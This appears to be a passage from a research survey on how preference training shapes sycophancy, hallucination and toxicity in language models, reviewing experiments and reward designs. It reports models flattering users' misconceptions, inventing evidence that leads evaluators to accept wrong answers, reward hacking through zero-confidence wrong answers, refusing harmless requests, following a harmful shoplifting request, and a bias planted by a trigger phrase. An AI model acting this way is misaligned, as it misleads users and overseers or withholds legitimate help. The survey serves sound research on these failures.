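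Sharma and colleagues tested raters and reward models on 266 common misconceptions. They compared a convincingly written sycophantic answer, which endorsed the misconception, with a bare correction and with a correction that included an explanation. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher about 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

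Shapira and colleagues worked out when optimization turns such preferences into more sycophancy. For a prompt that states a false belief, let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that endorse the belief. Let $M_{\text{agree}}$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the endorsing answers, and $M_{\text{correct}}$ the average over the correcting ones. (They define $\beta$ the other way round, so that a larger value means stronger optimization.) After tilting, the share of endorsing answers changes by

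$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(M_{\text{agree}} - M_{\text{correct}})}{p\,M_{\text{agree}} + (1-p)\,M_{\text{correct}}}$$

Sycophancy increases exactly when $M_{\text{agree}}$ exceeds $M_{\text{correct}}$. Under weak optimization, this happens when endorsing answers score higher on average. Under strong optimization, a few endorsing answers with extremely high scores can dominate the average and increase sycophancy even if most endorsing answers score poorly.

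Shapira and colleagues infer that optimization barely increases agreement with a false belief when the model is confident in the correct answer, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. This holds only if optimization is weak enough. If 2% of answers endorse the false belief before optimization and $M_{\text{agree}}$ is 100 times $M_{\text{correct}}$, the share rises to 67%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a uniform reward advantage of 0.46 points for the agreeing answers is enough to produce that ratio.

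They also traced the reward gap back to the comparisons. If the reward model can fit people's choices exactly, endorsing answers score higher on average only if the average log-odds of preferring an endorsing answer to a correcting one is positive. Endorsing answers can win most comparisons without meeting this condition, because a few strong preferences for corrections can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose endorsing answers beat ordinary corrections 60% of the time but lose to excellent corrections 99.9% of the time, and one correction in ten is excellent. Endorsing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 6.91$, or about −0.33, so corrections earn the higher average reward.

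Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X was wrong. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The correcting answers scored higher on the rest, so these reward models did learn something about truth.

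The measured gap also predicted whether optimization would increase sycophancy. As $n$ grew, best-of-n chose more sycophantic answers on prompts where endorsing answers scored higher, and fewer on the other prompts. The study tested no human raters. The researchers also instructed a model to write the endorsing and correcting answers, so the 30 to 40% figure may not describe the answers a policy would produce unprompted.

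Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters favor agreement. Raters may prefer a supportive answer even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the belief and think the false answer is true. If the second explanation matters, sycophancy should be worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because the rater is then the user. They haven't tested this prediction. OpenAI has said that such user ratings contributed to the flattering ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025.

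They proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in such answers is $\beta\log(M_{\text{agree}}/M_{\text{correct}})$, or zero if that number is negative. They proved that this penalty changes the optimized policy as little as possible, but didn't train a model with it. The penalty requires a program that reliably detects endorsement, and a policy could learn to exploit that program's mistakes too.

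### Wrong answers accepted after training

Preference training could also change a model's answers in ways that lead raters to make more mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this by having people judge answers the model gave before and after training.

For question answering, the researchers hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each question was about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and had two possible answers. The model argued for one answer, and the evaluator had three minutes to decide which was right and could consult the passage. For programming, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. The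 researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. Readers without a time limit had established the right answers about the passages, and an average of 34 tests per problem determined whether a program was correct.

The policies were open models with 7 billion parameters, trained with PPO. For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they used test results instead of a learned reward model. A program earned 1 point if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests.

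| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers accepted as right, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely improved in any of them. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the wrong answers were. Evaluators spent as long on the trained model's answers as on the earlier ones, or slightly longer, which rules out carelessness as the reason for their errors.

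The untrained models also made up evidence, but it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the invented evidence better supported the chosen answer. In one case, an evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of made-up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

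When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, the model gave more correct answers, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose much less. The flawed reward, rather than PPO itself, therefore seems to have caused most of the problem.

### A faulty setup

It is less clear whether ordinary preference training would have the same effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious faults in the original code. It cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models were given the question and the argument but not the passage. The policy often couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognize it, so a persuasive argument was the main thing left to reward. When they reran the original setup, the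 trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving the full passage to both the reward model and the policy. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

The rerun doesn't show which change made the difference. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages short again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the reward hacking didn't return. This undercuts their claim that the missing text entirely explains it. They also didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. In the programming experiment, the code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited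 programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

The original researchers replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that widely used training software also shortens long inputs, and said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. That is reasonable to study, but their paper presented the setup as standard practice and didn't mention the shortened inputs or the withheld passage.

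The dispute concerns the training and does not affect the measurements of people. Before any preference training, evaluators with the full passage and three minutes misjudged more than 40% of the answers. When a general reward model could read the passage, maximizing its score made the policy more accurate. Whether a reward model favors true answers thus depends partly on whether it has the information to recognize them. It often lacks that information for open questions about obscure facts.

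### When the model's own answers skew the comparisons

A reward model can also learn to favor the wrong features when raters judge well. Developers usually collect comparisons between answers written by the model they are training. If that model's better answers share an irrelevant or harmful feature, raters will keep choosing answers with that feature, and the data won't include their reasons. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) demonstrated this with a deliberately altered model.

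Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, to answer prompts containing the words "can you" with a good answer that mentioned "AI" about half the time and a poor answer that didn't the rest of the time. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the highest- and lowest-ranked answers formed a preference pair. In 41% of pairs, the preferred answer mentioned "AI" and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse occurred in 0.1%. People who labeled answers in the same way produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%.

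When two answers had similar content, the judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings scored the answer with "AI" higher in 77% of such pairs. Training with PPO or DPO then raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19% to 100%, and GPT-4.1 also rated the answers better overall.

Best-of-n amplified more serious biases as well, including claims that one gender is superior, praise for militarism and promotion of particular brands. Even with outside reward models that had no such bias, best-of-n chose more biased answers as $n$ grew, because the biased answers were better in other respects. When the researchers made the biased and unbiased answers equally good, the amplification disappeared.

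Hahm and colleagues built the link between quality and bias into their model, so their experiment can't show how often such links arise by accident. The effect would extend to hallucination only if a model wrote better answers when it invented details than when it admitted ignorance. This is plausible for obscure questions, where an invented answer can be specific and fluent while an honest one contains little information. Developers could check this by comparing invented and honest answers of similar length and polish.

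## Training experiments aimed at hallucination

Raters miss many false claims, and reward models are trained on their judgments. Yet preference training reduced invented content in its best-known early test. On tasks based on a given text, labelers marked 21% of InstructGPT's outputs as containing made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. Researchers have since designed rewards that target false statements directly, but models have learned to exploit several of those too.

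### Where InstructGPT's improvement came from

*Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, reported that the models made up facts less often than GPT-3. InstructGPT went through supervised fine-tuning before preference training, so this comparison measures the effect of both stages together. OpenAI also reported that the rate of invented content was 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% after supervised fine-tuning on labelers' answers, and 17.2% after preference training. The whole improvement therefore came from supervised fine-tuning, and the rate more than doubled during preference training.

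(The 17.2% probably differs from the paper's 21% because the paper pools three model sizes. The toxicity scores in the announcement match those of the largest models, which suggests that it covers only that size.)

A likely reason for the increase is that labelers preferred fuller answers, which leave more room for unsupported details. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told the labelers to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness. Nobody tested this explanation by comparing answers of equal length.

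Preference training looked much better on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models with a plain prompt and with an added instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Other trained models judged the answers.

| Model | True, plain prompt | True and informative, plain prompt | True, cautious prompt | True and informative, cautious prompt |
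|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.5% | 27.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |
| PPO without the ordinary-text term | 75.5% | 75.2% | 94.4% | 58.8% |
| InstructGPT | 71.2% | 68.9% | 61.0% | 31.5% |

With the plain prompt, supervised fine-tuning made answers true more often, mostly by making them uninformative. Preference training then raised the share that were both true and informative from 27% to 69%. But the cautious prompt made InstructGPT less truthful and the other three models more truthful. The version trained without the term that rewards predicting ordinary text did far better with this prompt, so the benefit depended on training details that have little to do with people's preferences.

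None of these results provides much evidence about open questions on obscure facts. Labelers can check an output against a given text in summarization, questions about the text and information extraction, but these tasks made up only 8.7% of the prompts used to train the reward model. Open questions made up 12.4%, and free-form writing 45.6%. TruthfulQA contains open questions, but they concern common misconceptions rather than obscure facts.

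### What teaches a model to invent

Imitation is also safer when the model works from a text, because a labeler's summary should contain only facts that the model can see, whereas an answer to an open question may contain facts the model never learned. Schulman raised this concern about supervised fine-tuning, and *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) tested it.

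Gekhman et al. (2024) first sampled a model's answers to short factual questions to find out which facts it already knew. They then fine-tuned it on sets of questions with different proportions of unfamiliar facts. The model learned the unfamiliar answers much more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it made more errors about things it had known before, roughly in proportion to the number of unfamiliar answers learned. Stopping training early prevented most of these additional errors.

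In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers it saw for unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. If those answers stated specific facts, the model does too. When the researchers replaced them with "I don't know", the model tended to say that. A labeler can't see what a model knows, but the researchers got around this by testing the model before choosing the example answers.

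Training a model on accurate examples can make it less accurate. In *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), biographies that a model wrote with the help of retrieved documents contained fewer errors than those it wrote without them, but fine-tuning the model on the more accurate biographies made it less factual. Lin and colleagues also blamed the rewards used in ordinary preference training for false claims, because they tend to favor longer and more detailed answers.

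A reward that favors longer biographies can increase hallucination even if it never favors a false detail over a true one. Suppose a model can give five prominent facts about a person, each with a 95% chance of being right. A biography with only those facts would have an error rate of 5%. Adding five obscure details, each with a 60% chance of being right, would raise the error rate to 22.5%.

Models can also be rewarded for correct final answers, which a program can check against an answer key. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared six models trained to reason at length before answering with ordinary counterparts on three benchmarks, and reported much higher hallucination rates in the reasoning models. Only two of the six reasoning models had themselves gone through large-scale reinforcement learning. The other four had learned by imitating text written by one of those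 two, DeepSeek-R1. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the reward from that of imitating long chains of reasoning, and Gekhman and colleagues' result gives some reason to suspect imitation. One of the benchmarks also measured how often a model picked the wrong one of two given answers, an error that doesn't involve making anything up.

Li and Ng then examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 had not. Most of R1's errors came from mistaken reasoning steps. Because they selected only cases where R1 did worse, the sample shows how R1 went wrong but not how often.

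They also offer a theoretical explanation. If a model rarely answers a question correctly, almost all its attempts earn 0 and give it nothing to learn from. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never receives a signal to change. This explains why false answers might survive training, but not why training would produce more of them. A simpler explanation is that a reward of 0 for both errors and abstentions encourages guessing, just as right-or-wrong benchmarks do.

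### Rewards based on fact-checking

The most direct remedy is to replace the rater's overall judgment with a check of each claim. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues did this in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They sampled several answers to each prompt, split them into individual claims and estimated the share that were true. They then paired the answers for DPO, marking the one with the higher share as preferred. One version checked claims against Wikipedia, while the other used the model's own confidence in each claim and needed no outside source.

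Models with 7 billion parameters made 58% fewer factual errors in biographies and 40% fewer in answers to medical questions than Llama 2 Chat, which was trained on ordinary human preferences. The training algorithm was the same kind that developers use with ordinary preferences, so preference pairs can reduce hallucination considerably when the preferred answer is the more accurate one.

A model scored on the share of its claims that are true can raise its score by saying less, or by making true statements that don't address the question. An answer with three claims, all true, scores 100%, while one with 18 true claims out of 20 scores only 90%, even though it contains six times as many true claims.

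*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in reinforcement learning, where a reward for accuracy alone led to less detailed and less relevant answers. The paper's reward instead combines the accuracy of claims, the amount of detail, and relevance to the question. On six benchmarks, the hallucination rate fell by 23.1 percentage points on average and the amount of detail rose by 23%. The three parts need to be balanced because rewarding detail brings back some of the incentive that Lin and colleagues had blamed for hallucination.

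*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses an all-or-nothing reward instead. A checker compares an answer with retrieved documents, and the answer gets 1 point if it is entirely correct and 0 otherwise. This penalizes doubtful claims much more heavily. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. Adding an eleventh with a 50% chance would lower the expected share of true claims only from 95% to 91%, but it would lower the chance that the whole answer is right from 60% to 30%.

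Training with this reward lowered the hallucination rate in open-ended writing by 39.3%. It also reduced wrong answers on two sets of short questions by 44.4% and 21.7%, partly because the models learned to say "I don't know". The models did not get worse at skills such as mathematics and coding. An answer that makes no claims contains no errors, so something besides this reward, such as a KL penalty, has to keep the model from declining every request.

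Li and Ng's method fact-checks the reasoning that precedes an answer. It splits the reasoning into sentences and gives each one 1 point if the supplied evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. It then adds the average of these scores to a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. If an answer scores well overall but includes a contradicted sentence, the method also makes that sentence less likely while making the rest more likely.

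They report fewer hallucinations and better mathematical reasoning in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But the combined reward could still be exploited. A response that copies ten sentences from the evidence and then gives a wrong answer earns 1 point, the same as a response that reaches the right answer through sentences the evidence neither supports nor contradicts.

### Rewards for abstaining

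Short factual questions allow a simpler approach, because a program can sort responses into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. *TruthRL* (2025) gives these 1, −1 and 0 points respectively, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026). By the threshold rule, answering raises the expected score only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. A model trained this way has a single level of caution, which may be too low for medical advice and too high for a pub quiz.

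Kalai et al. proposed stating a confidence threshold $p$ in the prompt and deducting $p/(1-p)$ points for a wrong answer. In 2026, Wu et al. trained a model on such prompts, but it hallucinated about equally often whatever the threshold. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning many thresholds at once. He et al. traced the failure to the training algorithm.

The algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples a group of responses to each question and compares their rewards. A response becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The advantage of response $i$ is

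$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, $\bar R$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of rewards in the group. The division puts easy and hard questions on the same scale, but it can also cancel out the size of a penalty.

For example, a group might contain six wrong answers and two abstentions. A wrong answer loses 0.11 points at a threshold of 10% and 9 points at a threshold of 90%. The table shows the resulting advantages with and without the division.

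| Threshold | Abstention, divided | Wrong answer, divided | Abstention, undivided | Wrong answer, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| 90% | +1.73 | −0.58 | +6.75 | −2.25 |

With the division, the model learns to abstain equally strongly in both cases. The same cancellation happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome. The size of the penalty can matter only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare and became rarer as training continued. This also applies to a fixed penalty. Doubling the penalty in a reward like TruthRL's would have no effect on most groups, so the model may not learn the threshold calculated from the reward.

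He and colleagues removed the division. The penalty for a wrong answer then grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%, so a few prompts with very high thresholds can dominate training. They therefore multiplied all three rewards by $(1-p)^b$ and raised $b$ gradually from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 90%, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −9 at the start of training. By the end, they score 0.1 and −0.9. The ratio between the two stays the same, and so does the confidence above which answering is worthwhile.

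They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 30,000 questions, half of them mathematical and half about facts in supplied documents. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate on eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, but its accuracy still fell short of the 90% set in the strictest prompts.

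The extra caution reduced right answers as well as wrong ones. If we treat these averages as coming from a single benchmark, wrong answers fell from about 26% of all questions to 10%, while right answers fell from 55% to 41%. Nearly half of the additional abstentions thus replaced answers that would have been right. That may be a good trade for a user who asked for 90% reliability, but a poor one for someone who didn't mind a few errors.

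### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Instead of abstaining, a model can answer and state how likely it is to be right. RLCR, which Damani, Puri and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combines a point for a correct answer with a penalty for misjudged confidence. If the model states confidence $c$, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - (1-c)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -c^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

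The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to grade probabilities. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99 points, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. If the model's actual chance of being right is $q$, its expected reward is

$$q\left[1-(1-c)^2\right] - (1-q)\,c^2 = 2qc - c^2$$

The expected reward is highest at $c = q$, where it equals $q^2$. If a model has a 30% chance of giving an obscure birthday correctly, its expected reward is −0.27 when it states 90% confidence and 0.09 when it states 30%. A more accurate model can also earn a higher expected reward, because $q^2$ rises with $q$.

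The two parts must be balanced carefully. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that if the penalty is doubled, a model earns more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence than by answering honestly whenever $q$ is below 50%. The deliberately wrong answer earns 0, because the model correctly predicted that it would fail. The expected reward for answering honestly is $q(2q-1)$, which is −0.12 for the birthday question.

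Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and they call a model selective when it gives up mainly on harder questions. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with different rewards. In one dataset, the model answered questions from supplied documents, but the researchers had removed two at random, so some answers were missing. Another dataset contained mathematics problems. The table gives the share of correct answers after training and the chance of being right below which giving up has a higher expected reward than answering.

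| Reward | Giving up pays below | Documents, easy | Documents, medium | Documents, hard | Mathematics, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | Never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| RLCR with double penalty | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness with logarithmic penalty | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

With the double penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy document questions and by more than half on hard ones. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Accuracy was nearly the same under the two rewards that never favor giving up. With the Brier penalty alone and no point for correctness, accuracy dropped to almost zero on every dataset, because a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence is perfectly calibrated.

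Some of this may not count as hacking. Tan and colleagues treat an abstention as a wrong answer, but "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 is an honest reply to a question the model probably can't answer. The double penalty produces the same 50% threshold as TruthRL, which is designed to make models abstain below it.

The mathematics result is harder to defend, because the model stopped solving easy problems it could have learned to solve. This is possibly because the model's chance of being right was below the threshold on most problems early in training, so giving up earned more reward than answering before the model had improved. But the incentive doesn't always cause this collapse. On another set of mathematics problems, the double penalty left accuracy almost unchanged even at the hardest level, where the model was right only about a third of the time.

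Rewards that adapt to the model's own performance can create similar problems. *SAVOR* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer questions about images, using rewards for correctness, calibration, well-judged abstention and claims that match the image, plus a small length penalty to discourage padding. On a set of misleading questions about which objects appear in a picture, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 8.5 percentage points, compared with 27.2 for a model trained with GRPO but without the calibration reward.

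The abstention part of their reward gives a bonus for abstaining if most of the model's sampled responses to the question were wrong, and a penalty otherwise, so it doesn't need a list of unanswerable questions. But if the grader counts abstentions as wrong, the abstentions themselves can trigger the bonus. Suppose a model would answer a question correctly 60% of the time if it tried, but abstains in five of its eight sampled responses. At most three responses can then be right, so all five abstentions may earn the bonus.

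## Training experiments aimed at toxicity

Toxicity should be easier to train away than hallucination, because a rater can recognize an insult without looking anything up. Raters should therefore prefer civil answers to toxic ones, and training should make toxic ones less likely.

Suppose toxic answers lose a share $q$ of their comparisons with civil ones. A reward model that fits these choices will score the toxic answers $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ points lower. If that gap is the same for every pair, exponential tilting multiplies the odds of a toxic answer by

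$$\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the KL penalty coefficient. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds fall by a factor of 81 if toxic answers lose 90% of the time. They stay the same if toxic answers lose half the time, and more than double if they lose only 40%. So the method works only if raters mark toxic answers down. A rater who puts helpfulness first might not do so when a user has asked for an insult and only one of the answers supplies it.

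Preference training can push a model towards toxicity as well as away from it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues) describes an accident with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in which a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The model still wrote natural language, but training pushed it towards negative sentiment.

The comparisons also have to include toxic answers. If one answer in 1,000 is toxic, only about one random pair in 500 contains a toxic answer and a civil one. If 30% of answers are toxic, 42% of pairs do.

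### InstructGPT: obedience more than restraint

InstructGPT's training met neither condition well. During training, labelers put helpfulness above harmlessness. Toxic answers also seem to have been rare on the customer prompts that supplied most of the data. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers mark outputs that were sexual, violent or insulting to a protected group, but found too few to establish any difference between models.

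To measure toxicity, the researchers took 5,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Each model continued them with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. The table gives the average Perspective scores for the models with 175 billion parameters. The last column gives the difference in score between the offensive and respectful conditions.

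| Model | No instruction | Told to be respectful | Told to be offensive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 | 0.052 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 | 0.057 |
| PPO without the ordinary-text term | 0.228 | 0.205 | 0.427 | 0.222 |
| InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 | 0.204 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, according to Ouyang and colleagues, although its average toxicity score was 16% lower. The two figures can differ because the count depends on the threshold for calling an output toxic. When told to be offensive, InstructGPT was far more toxic than GPT-3, even on innocuous sentence openings.

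The instructions changed InstructGPT's toxicity about four times as much as GPT-3's. Supervised fine-tuning barely changed this sensitivity, so the increase probably came from preference training. Preference training probably didn't cause the lower toxicity under the respectful instruction, because the model that had only imitated labelers' answers scored 0.199, almost the same as InstructGPT's 0.196. This comparison is imperfect because the imitation-only model went through its example answers 16 times, while InstructGPT went through them twice before reinforcement learning.

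Human ratings gave similar results to Perspective's scores. GPT-3, the imitation-only model and InstructGPT continued 1,729 prompts, with and without the respectful instruction. Labelers scored how toxic each continuation was and how plausibly it followed from the sentence opening, then ranked the continuations. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 with the instruction and about equally toxic without it. Labelers considered all three models less toxic than they would expect from the sentence openings.

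The imitation-only model was the least toxic of the three, but its continuations were also the least plausible, and labelers liked them least. Labelers had instructions to give toxicity priority whenever all the continuations were plausible, so they probably didn't dislike the text for being civil. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the model may have written very short or broken continuations, and a model can easily get a low toxicity score by writing very little.

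InstructGPT didn't show less bias than GPT-3 either, even when instructed to be respectful. Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs that differ only in the group they refer to. For example, a worker is named Carl in one sentence and Jerome in the other. They measured how evenly each model divided its probability between the two sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1 bit, where 1 means no preference. InstructGPT scored 0.413, almost the same as GPT-3. With the respectful instruction, its score fell to 0.243, which counts as more bias. Any strong preference counts as bias on this measure, whether or not it follows a stereotype, and the researchers saw no clear pattern to the sentences the model favored.

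InstructGPT also complied when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. It suggested switching bar codes and bribing or threatening an employee, whereas GPT-3 continued the prompt with more questions, such as how to get away with murder. Ouyang and colleagues considered this tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. Preference training had made the model much better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

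### Separate comparisons for harmlessness

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected comparisons of harmfulness, which InstructGPT's training lacked. Crowdworkers compared replies for helpfulness, but they also did red teaming, in which they tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with a crime, such as a bank robbery. They then chose the more harmful of two replies, and training treated the other reply as the better one. The researchers gathered about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 from red teaming, mostly with 52-billion-parameter models.

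They then trained one set of models on helpfulness alone and another on both kinds of comparison. Crowdworkers found the helpfulness-only models far easier to provoke. The models trained on both were much less harmful and still very helpful. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, also describes them as significantly more harmless than the helpfulness-only models. These results are good evidence that preference training can reduce harmful output when the comparisons include such output and the reward penalizes it.

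Crowdworkers' judgments of harm combine toxic language with dangerous advice, so they don't show how much toxic language alone declined. They also can't be compared with InstructGPT's Perspective scores. Bai and colleagues' model remained somewhat obedient, and was more likely to write something explicit or offensive when they asked it to imitate a writing style. Asked to summarize the violent novel *Blood Meridian* as a "valley girl", it gave a flippant account of the slaughter of Native Americans.

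The reward model could also detect harm in unfamiliar conversations. Bai and colleagues tested it on Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a set of a few thousand conversations between people and AI systems in which harmful AI responses are labeled. The model gave the harmful responses significantly lower scores than the others.

On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model preferred the right answer 86% of the time. In its most confident mistakes, it preferred well-written but subtly wrong or misleading answers to honest but unhelpful ones. For a question about how US presidential elections work, it strongly preferred a long explanation that gave the total number of electors as 270 (there are 538) to an answer that admitted ignorance. Anthropic's researchers had written both answers, which may therefore have been unlike anything in the training data.

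Crowdworkers had similar trouble. Bai and colleagues didn't expect them to check many facts, and found that the workers often preferred replies with broken web links. The same training therefore penalized harmful replies much more reliably than false ones.

### The price of refusal

A model can avoid insulting anyone by refusing every request. Red-teaming comparisons encourage refusal because the least harmful reply to a request for a robbery plan may be "I can't answer that," while the most helpful reply is a good plan. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at choosing the less harmful reply, and one trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at choosing the more helpful reply.

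A reward model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons could learn both, and larger models learned them better. When the researchers gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters but only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones.

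Early in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Replies to red-teaming prompts already scored near the top of the range seen in the harmlessness data, while replies to ordinary requests could still improve.

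This is reward hacking in the ordinary sense, because the model earned a high score on sensitive prompts in a way that made it less useful. The strategy was easy to learn because a model only has to recognize harmful requests to refuse them, whereas each helpful answer requires knowledge of the subject.

The data collection method made the problem worse. Because crowdworkers always chose the more harmful reply, red-teaming conversations became more harmful as they went on, and the training data contained few examples of thoughtful answers to harmful requests several turns in. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they compared to hostage negotiation. They recommended that future crowdworkers choose the best reply instead. In an early version of the task, crowdworkers had to provoke harm while picking the least harmful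 reply, which confused some of them and often led to mistakes in the data.

As a partial fix, the researchers used more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. The policy then showed no apparent improvement on held-out harmlessness comparisons, and they suspected that the larger share of these prompts was the reason. Their final model still refused to say who the most beautiful person was, saying that an AI assistant has no opinions about beauty. But it gave a full answer when asked whether people with mental illness are crazy, and rejected the idea.

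Some refusals of harmless requests are unavoidable when a model can't tell which requests are harmful. The reasoning is the same as for abstaining from a doubtful answer. If answering a harmless request earns $h$ points, answering a harmful one costs $d$ points and refusing earns nothing, refusal is the better choice whenever the probability $p$ of harm satisfies

$$p > \frac{h}{h+d}$$

If the penalty for a harmful answer is nine times the reward $h$ for a harmless one, the model should refuse anything with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. It will then refuse every request that looks 20% likely to be harmful, although four out of five of these are innocent. If only harmlessness is rewarded, a harmless answer scores no higher than a refusal, so $h$ is zero and the model should refuse whenever there is any risk.

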